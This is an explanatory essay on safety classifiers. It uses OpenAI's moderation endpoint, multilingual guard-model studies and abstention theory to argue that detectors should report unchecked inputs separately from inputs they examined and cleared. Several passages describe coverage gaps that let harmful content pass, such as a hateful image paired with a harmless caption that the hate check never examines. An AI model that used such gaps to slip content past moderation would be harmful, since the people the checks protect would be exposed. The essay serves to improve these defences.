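# Why safety classifiers should distinguish an unchecked input from a safe one

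## What a harm detector reports when it cannot assess an image

A harm detector, also called a safety classifier or guard model, is a program that estimates whether content contains harmful material. Social networks run these detectors on posts and pictures, and chatbot companies run them on users' messages and the chatbot's replies. Each detector covers a fixed list of categories of harm, such as hate, violence or self-harm, and a category that works on text may not work on images. The detector's designers therefore have to decide what it should return for a category it cannot assess. Some detectors return a zero or "not flagged", which is also what they return for content they have examined and found harmless. Software that receives this result can't tell the two cases apart, so it may let unexamined content through as if it had passed a check.

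### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most harm detectors take content from a developer's software and give it a score between 0 and 1 for each category, with higher scores for stronger signs of harm. A threshold turns each score into a yes or a no. If the threshold for hate is 0.5, a score of 0.7 produces a flag and a score of 0.3 does not. The detector then sets an overall flag, usually if at least one category is flagged. The developer decides what happens next, such as publishing the post, hiding it, or passing it to a human moderator.

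A detector can miss harmful posts or flag harmless ones. Suppose that 10,000 posts arrive and 200 of them are harmful. The prior rate, which is the share of harmful content before any check, is 2%. The detector flags 180 of the 200 harmful posts and 98 of the 9,800 harmless ones. The 20 harmful posts it misses are false negatives, and the 98 harmless posts it flags are false positives. Recall is the share of harmful posts that the detector catches, here 180 out of 200, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, here 180 out of 278, or about 65%. Raising the threshold for flagging a post generally produces fewer false positives and more false negatives.

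A recall figure applies only to the kind of content it was measured on. A detector with 90% recall on hateful text may have zero recall on hateful images because it does not assess images for hate.

### OpenAI's moderation endpoint

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a widely available harm detector. A developer's software sends it text or images over the internet and gets back scores and flags. The endpoint is free, and the model behind it dates from September 2024. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) presents that model as built on GPT-4o, the company's general-purpose model at the time, and as the first behind the endpoint to take images as well as text.

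The model has thirteen categories. According to OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide for developers, all thirteen work on text and only six work on images:

- two for violence (`violence` and `violence/graphic`);
- three for self-harm (`self-harm`, `self-harm/intent` and `self-harm/instructions`);
- `sexual`, which covers sexual content in general.

The other seven categories support only text. There are two each for harassment, hate and "illicit" content (advice on how to commit crimes), plus `sexual/minors`, which covers sexual content involving people under 18. OpenAI says that if a developer sends an image without any text, the model "will return a score of 0 for these unsupported categories".

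The guide discloses this gap near the end, in a note above the category table, but the score of 0 that OpenAI chose to represent it is misleading. When OpenAI launched the model, it described the scores as calibrated, which means that they should match real frequencies. About 30% of the items that score 0.3 for hate, for example, should break the hate policy. A score of 0 for hate therefore means that the image is certainly not hateful. When the detector hasn't examined an image, the only basis for a score is the prior rate. If 2% of incoming images are hateful, as in the invented example, the calibrated score for an unexamined image is 0.02, and a score of 0 understates the risk.

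OpenAI does not explain why it returns a number for categories that do not work on images, but compatibility is a plausible reason. *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, OpenAI's announcement on its developer forum, stresses that the update is backwards compatible, and existing programs expected a number in every category. An empty value was technically possible, though. A user who compared the old and new models in a reply to the announcement reported that OpenAI's Python library returned "null", meaning no value, for the two illicit categories, which the older model lacks. By contrast, the documented result for a category that exists but does not work on images is zero. When a moderation check fails outright, OpenAI's newer combined interface can return an error in place of the scores.

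At the launch, OpenAI wrote that it was working to extend image support to more categories. More than two years later, the list has not grown. In late November 2026, OpenAI's guide still had the same category table and the same rule about zeros. The latest moderation entry in OpenAI's *Changelog*, which runs to 5 November 2026, is dated 4 June and describes a different feature, which lets developers request moderation scores together with a generated answer. *omni-moderation*, the model's page in OpenAI's catalogue, lists only one dated version, from September 2024.

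Some organisations can now check images for one of the seven categories. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published on 16 November 2026, announced a separate tool that detects child sexual abuse material in images and is open only to approved organisations. ROOST, which develops an open-source tool for human moderators, explains in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that approval requires some means of examining what OpenAI's tool flags and of passing reports on to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such material. The new tool has its own result type in OpenAI's programming reference, *Moderations*, but `sexual/minors` on the general endpoint remains text only. OpenAI tells developers not to send suspected abuse images to the general model at all, and its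 *Build with child safety in mind* warns that the general endpoint is no substitute for dedicated detection. A developer without approval who relies on the general endpoint still gets a reassuring `sexual/minors` result for every uploaded picture.

### One frame of a war film

The guide contains a complete response for a single image, a frame from a war film, sent without text. This is the best available example of what the endpoint returns in practice, and it does not quite match the rule about zeros. The response has one overall flag, `flagged`, and, for each category, a yes/no flag, a score, and a list called `category_applied_input_types`. Here are all thirteen categories in descending order of score, with scores rounded.

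| Category | Score | Flag | Applied input types |
|---|---|---|---|
| `violence` | 0.860 | true | image |
| `violence/graphic` | 0.377 | false | image |
| `harassment/threatening` | 0.0022 | false | (empty) |
| `harassment` | 0.0012 | false | (empty) |
| `self-harm` | 0.0011 | false | image |
| `self-harm/intent` | 0.0006 | false | image |
| `illicit` | 0.0005 | false | (empty) |
| `illicit/violent` | 0.0000004 | false | (empty) |
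| `hate` | 0.0000003 | false | (empty) |
| `hate/threatening` | 0.0000002 | false | (empty) |
| `sexual` | 0.0000002 | false | image |
| `sexual/minors` | 0.0000002 | false | (empty) |
| `self-harm/instructions` | 0.00000007 | false | image |

The overall flag is true because the endpoint sets it whenever at least one category is flagged, and here `violence` is. The graphic violence score of 0.377 was too low to be flagged. OpenAI's guide does not give the thresholds, but in the example that accompanied the 2024 forum announcement, a score of 0.63 for threatening harassment was flagged. If every category has the same threshold, it lies between those two scores.

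A false value in a yes/no flag doesn't show whether the model assessed the image. OpenAI defines each flag as true if the model flags the category and "false otherwise", which covers both images that the model assessed and cleared and images that it did not assess.

By the guide's rule, the seven text-only categories should all score 0 because the request contained no text, but none of them does. The text-only category `harassment/threatening` has the third-highest score in the response, 0.0022, and `harassment`, also text-only, scores slightly above `self-harm`, which does work on images. The lowest score belongs to `self-harm/instructions`, which the model did assess. No cut-off on the score would therefore separate the categories the model assessed from those it did not. Software that followed the guide's rule and treated an exact zero as "not supported" would count all seven text-only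 categories as checked.

OpenAI does not explain where these small numbers come from. The model may compute all thirteen outputs for any input, and the endpoint may not have overwritten the seven that are meaningless here. The numbers may instead be scores for an empty caption. The example may also be out of date. The same response, with the same identification number, appears in an unofficial copy of an earlier version of the guide, so OpenAI may have changed the endpoint's behaviour since then without updating the example. Developers should be prepared for either an exact zero or a tiny positive number, and should not treat either as a finding.

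In the last column, the empty list for `hate` and the entry "image" for `sexual` are the only signs in the response that the model assessed the frame for sexual content but not for hate. The scores for the two categories are nearly identical, at 0.0000003 and 0.0000002. A program that stores only the overall flag, or only the highest score, loses this information. If the image had been a hateful cartoon with no violence in it, the overall flag could well have been false, and such a program would have recorded the image as clean.

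### What the list of input types means

The definition of `category_applied_input_types` matters, and OpenAI has published more than one. Its guide defines the field as the input types that the category score "applies to". *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2 June 2026), a short OpenAI document about the same model, describes the endpoint as returning, "when relevant", the input types that "triggered" each category. These definitions describe different sets of input types.

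On the "applies to" reading, the field lists the input types that the model assessed for a given category. An empty list then means that the model assessed nothing for that category, and a list containing "image" next to a false flag means that it assessed the image and did not find enough to flag. On the "triggered" reading, the field lists only those assessed input types that raised a flag. An empty list then means only that nothing raised a flag, which the false flag already shows, and readers can't tell which input types, if any, the model assessed. In the war-film response, `hate` and `sexual` would both have empty lists, which would remove the only visible difference between an unchecked category and a cleared one.

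The examples support the "applies to" reading. In the war-film response, five categories (`sexual`, the three self-harm categories and `violence/graphic`) are marked false but still list "image". If the field recorded what triggered a flag, only `violence` would have an entry. OpenAI's *Create moderation* gives a second official example, a response to a request with both text and an image. Nine of its thirteen categories are not flagged, yet all nine list at least one input type. The `sexual` category lists "text, image" with a score of 0.0000016, which can hardly have triggered anything.

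Other OpenAI wording also suggests that the field reports coverage. In the programming reference, OpenAI again uses "applies to", and it allows only "text" in the list for `hate` but "text" or "image" in the list for `violence`. Those limits match the category table exactly. On the developer forum in 2024, OpenAI said the field showed which kinds of data "were taken into account". The June 2026 wording probably comes from older wording. In the unofficial copy of the earlier guide, OpenAI says the field shows which input types "were flagged", directly below the war-film response that contradicts this description.

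The "triggered" wording therefore looks like a mistake in the description rather than a change in the endpoint. The mistake matters because a developer who works from the June document alone will read an empty list as a good result when it is a bad one.

The field saves developers from copying OpenAI's table of which categories accept images into their own programs. A careful developer could use that table, along with a record of what the program sent, to work out which categories the model could have assessed. But OpenAI has said that it wants to extend image support, and it plans to keep upgrading the model behind the name `omni-moderation-latest`, so a copied table may one day be wrong without anyone noticing. A list that arrives with each response avoids this problem, provided the guide describes it accurately.

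Even on the better reading, "image" in the list shows only that the score applies to the image, not that it is accurate. The June document includes an accuracy table for all thirteen categories, under the heading "AUPRC (text only)". AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes a detector's precision at every level of recall in one number. A perfect detector gets 1, and one that guesses at random gets roughly the share of harmful items in the test set. OpenAI reports 0.950 for `sexual`, 0.875 for `violence`, 0.790 for `hate` and, at the bottom, 0.637 for `harassment/threatening`. The table has no figures for images, even for the six categories that accept them. The document therefore offers no measure of reliability for image scores such as the 0.86 for violence in the war film, although that score is obviously right.

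### A harmless caption with a hateful image

Most pictures on the internet come with a caption, a message or a comment, which creates a case that is easier to overlook than an image by itself.

If a developer submits a cartoon that ridicules an ethnic group and its caption, "Greetings from the seaside", in one request, the model assesses only the caption for `hate`. It returns a low score, say 0.0001, sets the flag to false and lists "text" as the only applied input type. These results are correct for the caption, but the cartoon has no effect on the score. OpenAI's own example of a request with text and an image shows the same pattern, with a hate score of 0.0076, no flag, and "text" as the only entry in the list.

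The warning in the guide covers only images sent "without accompanying text", so it does not apply to this post, which has text. The response also has no suspicious zero or empty list. A developer who had learned from the war-film response to look for empty lists would conclude that the model had checked the whole post for hate. For each category, the software should instead take the input types it sent and remove those in the list. Any that remain are unchecked. The war film was sent as an image alone and its list is empty, so the image remains. For hate in the seaside post, removing "text" from "text and image" also leaves the image. For `violence` in the same post, nothing remains, because the model applies that category to both text and images.

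This is why coverage has to consist of pairs, each with a category and a part of the content. "Checked for hate" is neither true nor false of the seaside post as a whole, because the check for hate covered the caption but not the cartoon. OpenAI's list gives kinds of input rather than individual parts, which is enough here only because the post has one part of each kind.

Some posts are harmful only because of how the text and image combine. A caption that is innocent beneath a photograph of an animal can be a racist insult beneath an ordinary portrait of a person. To catch this, a detector has to assess the two together. OpenAI stated in 2024 that the model can evaluate an image "in isolation or in conjunction with text", but only for the six categories that accept images, which do not include hate or harassment. A correct score for the caption therefore does not show whether the post as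 a whole is racist.

A harmless caption may be weak evidence that an image is safe, since people who post hateful images often write hateful captions. If 2% of images are hateful before any check, a harmless caption could lower the probability for its own image a little, depending on how much captions and images tend to agree, but it cannot lower it to anything like 0.0001. A poster who wants the image to pass can also choose a harmless caption.

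## Safe, uncertain and unchecked: the states that one low score can hide

Software may receive the same low score in very different situations. The content may be clearly harmless, ambiguous, or in a language that the detector handles badly. The detector may also have checked only half the content, crashed, or, in the case of an image, never assessed it at all.

The table defines seven states for one category and one piece of content. The question in each row separates that row's state from the one below it.

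| State | Definition | Separating question |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed negative | The detector examined the content for the category and did not find the harm. | Would a slightly stricter or looser reading of the policy change the verdict? If so, the content is ambiguous. |
| Uncertain: ambiguous | The detector examined the content, but the content supports both answers. | Do people who know the language and the setting disagree too? If they agree, the problem lies in the detector. |
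| Uncertain: unlike the training data | The detector examined the content, but training gave it too few similar examples for a reliable score. | On labelled examples of this kind, does the detector still tell harmful from harmless better than chance? If not, the content is unsupported. |
| Unsupported | The detector has no working ability to assess this category in this kind of content. | Did it assess some other part of the same content for this category? If so, the content is partly examined. |
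| Partly examined | The detector assessed some parts of the content for the category and left out others. | Would an identical request leave out the same parts again? If a retry could succeed, the check failed. |
| Check failed | The detector normally assesses such content, but a fault prevented a valid result. | Could a perfect detector have found this harm here? If not, the category is not applicable. |
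| Not applicable | The harm cannot occur in such content. | |

"Unchecked" covers unsupported content, failed checks and anything a partial check left out. The detector also examines nothing when a category does not apply to the input, but in that case there is nothing to find.

Computer security already makes similar distinctions. NIST's *Specification for the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format (XCCDF) Version 1.2*, an American standard for automated security checks, has separate results for a rule that passed ("pass"), one the tool could not finish evaluating ("error"), one the tool does not support ("notchecked") and one that does not apply to the machine ("notapplicable").

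### Hard cases

An assessed negative can be wrong. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five openly available systems in eleven languages on hateful statements that contain no slurs or explicit insults. In English, the guard model PolyGuard missed one of about 140 statements. That miss is still an assessed negative, because the state describes what the detector did, not whether it was right.

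Sabadin and colleagues illustrate ambiguity with the message "don't tell your mum about our chats", sent to a 13-year-old. It is alarming from an unknown adult, but innocent from an older sibling planning a surprise present. A detector that receives only this text may process it without error and still have no basis for judging whether the message is safe. If the developer's software had the rest of the conversation but did not send it, the conversation has been only partly examined, and sending more of it might resolve the ambiguity.

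Some guard models have a label for unclear content, such as "controversial" in Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which also uses "safe" and "unsafe". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a strict mode that treats "controversial" as unsafe and a loose mode that treats it as safe. On harmless messages that resemble hate, Sabadin and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen3Guard model flagged 40–50% in ten of the eleven languages when only "unsafe" counted, and 78–85% when "controversial" counted too. People can also disagree about such messages. The native speakers who labelled the French messages called 55% of the supposedly harmless ones hateful.

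When content is unfamiliar to a detector, people agree on how to label it but the detector does badly. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports that the guard model WildGuard scores 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic on one multilingual benchmark. These are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into a number from 0 to 100. Native Arabic speakers can judge Arabic content much more reliably. On the messages that Sabadin and colleagues used, individual speakers were right about 86% of the time, averaged over hateful and harmless ones. A smaller drop in a detector's performance does not make an input unchecked. The multilingual model in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) misses 22.2% of harmful chatbot replies in Hindi, against 4.6% in English, so the absence of a flag is still evidence that a Hindi reply is safe, though weaker evidence than in English.

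A classifier can process a message so poorly that it no longer makes sense to call the message examined. The simplest system that Sabadin and colleagues tested was a list of offensive words in over fifty languages, including Hindi. The Hindi entries are in Devanagari script, but the test messages were in Latin letters, as much informal Hindi online is. The program looked up every word and matched none, so it flagged no messages, hateful or harmless. These messages were therefore unsupported, even though the list nominally covers Hindi.

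The guard models did only slightly better. PolyGuard's seventeen training languages include Arabic and Hindi, and Qwen3Guard's developers report coverage of 119 languages. Sabadin and colleagues measured how often a detector scores a random hateful message above a random harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. PolyGuard and the larger Qwen3Guard model both got 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in romanised Hindi. The test was demanding because the hateful messages had no slurs, the harmless ones looked like hate, and the models' developers had designed them to judge requests to chatbots, not social media posts. Sabadin and colleagues also have a stake in a company that develops rival methods, although they did not test its product and have released their code.

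*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found similar weakness on the task guard models are meant for. The chatbot Grok 3 generated two safe and two unsafe requests in English for each scenario. The researchers machine-translated these into ten African languages, and annotators reviewed the translations. Because safe and unsafe requests were about equally common, guessing would give an F1 of roughly 50%. Nearly half of the guard models scored 53.1% or less. Llama Guard and WildGuard erred mainly by missing harm, which looks to a user like a safe result.

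When a classifier checks only part of an input, the omission is easy to overlook because the scores look complete. For example, a chatbot can often call tools, such as a web search, and the developer supplies a name and description for each one. When OpenAI moderates a request that includes tools, it checks the text that passes to and from them but not their names or descriptions, so harmful text in a description has no effect on the scores.

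A check may fail on only one side of a conversation. OpenAI's combined interface returns one result for the user's message and another for the chatbot's reply, and either can be an error. OpenAI's sample programs stop when either result is an error, but a program that treats a missing flag as false would record an unchecked reply as safe.

A category is "not applicable" when the harm it covers cannot occur in the input, such as a category for harmful chatbot replies when the chatbot has not replied. A score of 0 is then correct without any examination. If the harm can occur but the detector does not offer the category for that kind of content, the category is unsupported. For example, OpenAI's `hate` category is unsupported for images because it takes only text, although hate also occurs in pictures. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) evaluates how well models detect hateful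 memes across cultures.

### When "not applicable" means that the check found nothing

Some guard models use "not applicable" in another sense. *GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that receives a text and a list of safety policies and returns two labels. The first is "safe" or "unsafe". The second names the policy that the text violates, or is "not applicable". When the first label is "safe", the second is always "not applicable", and the training data follow the same rule.

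In GSPR, "not applicable" means that the model compared the text with the policies and found no violation. This causes no trouble within GSPR, because a text that violates no policy has no category to name. But it can mislead in a log that combines several tools, because "notapplicable" in NIST's standard means that a rule had no bearing on the target.

The verdict also depends on which policies are listed. Li and colleagues vary the policies that the model sees in training so that developers can later supply their own. If a developer's list omits self-harm, the model can return "safe, not applicable" without checking for it, and only a record of the list would reveal the omission. Li and colleagues also add a catch-all category, "others", to some training examples, which may catch part of what a list leaves out.

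### Why an unchecked zero is not evidence of safety

Medicine has a well-known version of the same mistake. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference between treatments. One trial compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins in 100 patients, although the researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800. At the usual 5% significance threshold, the trial had a 95% chance of finding no significant difference, whether the treatments were equally good or one was better by the margin that mattered. The researchers still concluded that the treatments were equally effective. When someone reports "no evidence", Altman and Bland advise first asking whether there is any information at all.

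The argument against unchecked zeros runs as follows:

1. A result is evidence that content is safe only if the result would probably have been different had the harm been present.
2. A detector that does not examine an image for hate returns the same 0 whether or not the image is hateful.
3. The 0 is therefore no evidence that the image is free of hate.

In Bayesian terms, the strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the content is harmful divided by its probability if the content is harmless. Multiplying the prior odds of harm by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio below 1 makes harm less likely, and a ratio of exactly 1 changes nothing. The philosopher Sober also defines strength of evidence this way and notes that other measures would need other definitions. The choice of measure doesn't matter here, because the usual ones all give no support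 when the two probabilities are equal.

Take again the invented 10,000 posts, of which 200 are harmful, and a detector with 90% recall. Suppose now that it wrongly flags 5% of the harmless posts, where the earlier detector flagged 1%. It clears 20 harmful posts and 9,310 harmless ones. The likelihood ratio of "not flagged" is 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105, and the probability of harm after an assessed negative is

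(0.02 × 0.10) / (0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.95) = 0.0020 / 0.9330 ≈ 0.21%.

For an unchecked post, the probability of a 0 is 1 in both cases, so the calculation becomes

(0.02 × 1) / (0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 1) = 2%.

An unchecked post is over nine times as likely to be harmful as one the detector examined and cleared. The higher false-positive rate barely affects this. If the rate were 1%, the probability that a cleared post is harmful would still round to 0.21%.

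Sabadin and colleagues measured the error rates of real detectors, so we can repeat the calculation for those detectors. The last column of this table again uses the invented prior of 2%.

| Detector and language | Hateful messages not flagged | Harmless messages not flagged | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, English | 8.6% | 73.8% | 0.12 | 0.24% |
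| Qwen3Guard 8B, Arabic | 63.4% | 71.3% | 0.89 | 1.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, romanised Hindi | 77.1% | 80.1% | 0.96 | 1.9% |
| Word list, romanised Hindi | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 2.0% |
| Word list, English | 60.7% | 47.3% | 1.28 | 2.6% |

On romanised Hindi messages, the word list ran normally but has a measured likelihood ratio of 1, so a pass doesn't change the probability of hate. In English, a pass from the same list makes hate slightly more likely, because the harmless messages often name groups or quote hateful language, which the list picks up, while the hateful ones avoid slurs. The ratios would differ on ordinary posts, perhaps greatly. But a developer who knows only that a detector ran cannot tell which row is closest to their own case.

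The opposing slogan is that absence of evidence *is* evidence of absence. An essay on Read the Sequences, a website about reasoning, proves this by showing that if seeing a sign makes a hypothesis more likely, failing to see it must make the hypothesis less likely. The essay adds that the strength of this evidence depends on how likely the cause was to produce the sign. A hateful cartoon that nobody examines cannot produce a flag, so by either slogan the lack of a flag is no evidence that the cartoon is safe.

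Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence*, doubts that probability alone explains when missing evidence counts as evidence of absence. Scientists who study the deep past draw conclusions from missing traces even when they had little hope of finding any. Brewer argues that a missing trace gives them a reason to investigate auxiliary hypotheses, such as whether the trace would have survived. For a harm detector, the corresponding hypothesis is that it could have detected the harm. If the harm belongs to an unsupported category, the developer already knows that this hypothesis is false.

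The argument is weakest in claiming that the result is *exactly* the same either way. The tiny positive scores in OpenAI's war-film example might carry a little information about the image, but OpenAI has published no error rates for them, so a developer cannot tell how much. Knowing that an item went unchecked can also be informative. If harmful images exceed a detector's size limit more often than harmless ones, an unchecked image is more than 2% likely to be harmful.

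### What a zero costs as a forecast

Scoring rules grade probability forecasts once the outcome is known. They can show how serious it is to treat an unchecked 0 as a probability, but different rules give very different answers.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 0 for an image that turns out to be hateful scores minus infinity, and no number of correct forecasts of 0 can make up for it. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends this rule where the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters, as it does here between 2% and 0.21%.

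The Brier score is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting harm as 1 and no harm as 0, so lower is better. If 2% of images are hateful, a constant forecast of 0 scores 0.02 × 1² = 0.0200 on average. A constant forecast of 0.02, the prior, scores 0.02 × 0.98² + 0.98 × 0.02² = 0.0196. Here are the average scores for four constant forecasts.

| Forecast for every unexamined image | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
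|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0200 | infinite |
| 0.0000003 (the war film's hate score) | 0.0200 | 0.300 |
| 0.02 (the prior rate) | 0.0196 | 0.098 |
| 0.05 | 0.0205 | 0.110 |

*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) proves that the true probability always gets the best expected Brier score, so the 2% prior beats a forecast of 0, but only by 0.0004, the square of 2%. A forecast of 5% does worse than a forecast of 0, as does any forecast above twice the true rate. *The problem with the Brier score* criticises the rule because it can give a flat zero a better score than a reasonable estimate of a rare event, which encourages forecasts that are too low.

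An audit of only 50 unexamined images has about a 36% chance of including no hateful ones. If it includes none, the zeros get the best possible score under both rules. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) warns that an observed Brier score of 0 may point to a serious error rather than a perfect model.

Plain accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is an even poorer guide. A program that examines nothing and always returns "not flagged" is correct on 98% of the invented posts, while the working detector, with its 5% false-positive rate, is correct on only 94.9%. Because most of the posts are harmless, skipping the check lowers accuracy only slightly and can even raise it.

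### Whether rarity makes zero close enough

Treating a 2% chance of harm as nearly zero is a small error for one post, but it adds up over many. About 200 of every 10,000 unexamined posts are harmful, compared with about 21 of every 10,000 that the detector examined and cleared.

The relative gap also persists when harm is rarer. If only one post in 1,000 is harmful, the probability of harm is 0.1% for an unchecked post and about 0.0105% for one that was checked and labeled negative. As harm becomes rarer, the ratio between these probabilities approaches 9.5, which is 0.95 divided by 0.10. An overall average can also hide places where harm is common. On a forum where 20% of images are hateful, an unchecked image with a score of zero has a 20% chance of being hateful.

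The reply is persuasive where very little harm is at stake. A company with a few dozen unexamined pictures a year and a low rate of harm may reasonably let them through. But that decision depends on how often such pictures are harmful and how much harm a miss would do, and someone who sees only a recorded 0 can't tell that there was a decision to make.

### Whether a warning in the documentation is enough

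OpenAI's guide warns careful readers about the zeros, but many programs receive the result only after other software has simplified it. The *OpenAI Moderation* page for any-guardrail, a software library from Mozilla.ai, describes how the library reduces OpenAI's response to an overall pass or fail called `valid`, the highest score, and a score and a yes/no flag for each category. The list of applied input types remains only in an attached copy of the original response.

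The library's documented input is text, which all thirteen categories support, so its result is accurate for what it received. If a program passes it only the caption of the seaside post, `valid` is true, and the result doesn't show that the post also had a cartoon. The programmer who later reads that value may never have seen OpenAI's guide.

Documentation can also overstate coverage. A developer who consulted PolyGuard's list of languages would have counted Hindi as covered. Sabadin and colleagues advise platforms not to treat a system's silence in a language it barely supports as a sign that nothing harmful happened, but a list of languages doesn't show which ones are barely supported. A guide can also describe only the gaps known when it was written, so a developer can't learn from it that the check on a particular reply failed.

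## Abstention: when a detector should decline to answer

A detector that cannot assess an image for hate could abstain instead of returning a score. Statisticians call this classification with a reject option. The classifier may give a label or abstain, and a person or another system decides the cases where it abstains. The theory assigns penalties to both abstentions and errors, and uses them to derive which cases the classifier should answer.

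### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, published a rule for abstaining in 1957 and analysed it further in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In the simplest version, all errors are equally bad, and abstaining is a fixed fraction as bad as an error. If that fraction is a tenth, the classifier should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 10%.

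Some of a harm detector's errors are much worse than others, so it needs the more general rule in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* by Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021). For each input, the classifier finds the label with the lowest expected loss. It abstains if even that loss is higher than the loss from abstaining.

With only two labels, a little algebra gives the thresholds. Let p be the probability that a post is harmful, M the cost of missing a harmful post, B the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless one, and R the cost of a human review. Suppose for now that reviewers make no mistakes. The expected costs are:

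- pM for allowing the post;
- (1 − p)B for blocking it;
- R for reviewing it.

Allowing a post has a lower expected loss than reviewing it when pM < R, that is, p < R/M. Blocking a post has a lower expected loss than reviewing it when (1 − p)B < R, that is, p > 1 − R/B. Posts between the two thresholds should go to review.

If a platform assigns a loss of 100 to a missed harm, 1 to a wrongful block and 0.5 to a review, it should allow posts with a probability of harm below 0.5%, block those above 50%, and review the rest. The range for review is wide because the loss from a missed harm is 200 times the loss from a review. If the loss from a review were more than about 0.99, the platform should review nothing, because either allowing or blocking each post would have a lower expected loss.

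### Applying the rule to an unchecked post

In the running example, the probability of harm is 2% for an unchecked post, 0.21% for a post the detector checked and did not flag, and about 27% for a post it flagged, since 180 of the 670 flagged posts are harmful. The table gives the expected loss for each action.

| Post | Cost of a miss | Allow | Block | Review | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
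| Assessed negative (0.21%) | 100 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Allow |
| Flagged (27%) | 100 | 26.9 | 0.73 | 0.50 | Review |
| Unchecked (2%) | 100 | 2.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 | Review |
| Unchecked (2%), no reviewers | 100 | 2.00 | 0.98 | not available | Block |
| Unchecked (2%) | 20 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.50 | Allow |

If software treats the zero recorded for an unchecked post as a 0% chance of harm, it will calculate an expected loss of 0 and allow the post. The true expected loss is 2, four times the loss from a review.

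Chow's rule does not require a platform to block everything its detector reports as unchecked. The platform blocks the unchecked post only if it has no reviewers and the loss from a miss is high. If that loss is 20, the platform allows the post, as it would have if it had mistaken the zero for a finding. But it now knows that the post is unchecked, and it can switch to review once more than 2.5% of unchecked posts are harmful, because review then has the lower expected loss.

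Under the same costs, having the detector check 10,000 posts saves the platform 2,665. If the posts are unchecked, the cheapest policy is to review them all, which costs 5,000. If the detector checks them, the platform allows the 9,330 it clears, including 20 harmful posts that cost 2,000. It reviews the 670 flagged posts for another 335, which brings the total to 2,335.

### Ambiguous, unfamiliar and unsupported inputs

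The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a classifier to abstain. In ambiguity rejection, the input falls in a region where the classifier cannot learn the right answer, either because similar inputs have different labels or because the model is too simple. In novelty rejection, the input is too unlike anything in the training data. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) keeps the same division.

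The two types of rejection roughly match the two uncertain states, ambiguous content and content unlike the training data. The match isn't exact because ambiguity rejection also covers content that is clear to people but hard for the model to classify.

Unsupported input is a different problem from novel input, as the frame from the war film shows. OpenAI's model accepts images and scores them for violence. A novelty check that compared the frame with the model's training images might find it ordinary. But the model does not score images for hate, and nothing in the frame reveals that.

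The developer's software can find the gap without anyone looking at the frame. It can check the input type against a list of supported combinations, which shows that `hate` does not accept images. The software can therefore abstain on hate before any model runs.

Hendrickx and colleagues describe a design that suits this case, the separated rejector, which is a filter that decides whether to pass an input to the classifier. It works with any classifier, saves computation and makes the reason for abstaining clear. Its main weakness is that it cannot learn from the classifier's mistakes, but this does not matter for an unsupported category, where the classifier makes no real predictions to learn from. A filter for unsupported input only has to look up a pair in a table, whereas a novelty filter has to estimate how strange an input is and set a threshold, and will therefore sometimes reject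 good inputs.

The lookup catches only declared gaps. It would have passed romanised Hindi messages to PolyGuard, whose list of languages includes Hindi, and it cannot detect in advance that a check will fail halfway through. It also doesn't settle what the platform should do with an input after the detector abstains. A detector that abstains on an ambiguous post can still supply a probability of harm for Chow's rule, but if it abstains on an unsupported image, the platform has to use the prior rate of harm for images of that kind.

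### Answering fewer cases to make fewer errors

A classifier that abstains on its hardest cases should make fewer errors on the rest. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) described this trade-off with two quantities, which *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) applied to modern image classifiers. The first is the answer rate, the share of cases that the classifier answers. The literature calls this "coverage", but that term could be confused with the set of categories and content parts that a detector has examined. The second is the selective risk, the average error on the answered cases. A developer can plot the risk at every answer rate and choose a point on the curve.

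El-Yaniv and Wiener also studied an extreme version in which the classifier may never be wrong when it answers. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) describes their strategy, in which the learner keeps all the classifiers in a chosen family that fit the training data and answers only when they all agree. This requires the family to contain a perfect classifier, which can't be expected for hate speech because people disagree about the labels.

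The gain from abstaining varies widely among moderation models. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined seven safety benchmarks into about 1,400 items, half harmful and half harmless, and ranked each model's answers by confidence. Sending the less confident half to reviewers reduced Qwen2.5-32B's error rate from 13.6% on all items to 4.4% on the remaining half. For OLMo-2-7B, the error rate fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%, because many of its mistakes were confident ones. Recalibrating the confidence scores made them better estimates of the chance that an answer was right, but it could not improve these results because it left the ranking unchanged.

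The ranking can also come from a separate model instead of a model's confidence in its own answers. *CorrectGuard* (2026) uses a separate model to predict whether a guard model's verdict is right. A platform that accepted a 10% error rate among unreviewed verdicts could let about 36% of Qwen3Guard's verdicts stand without further review.

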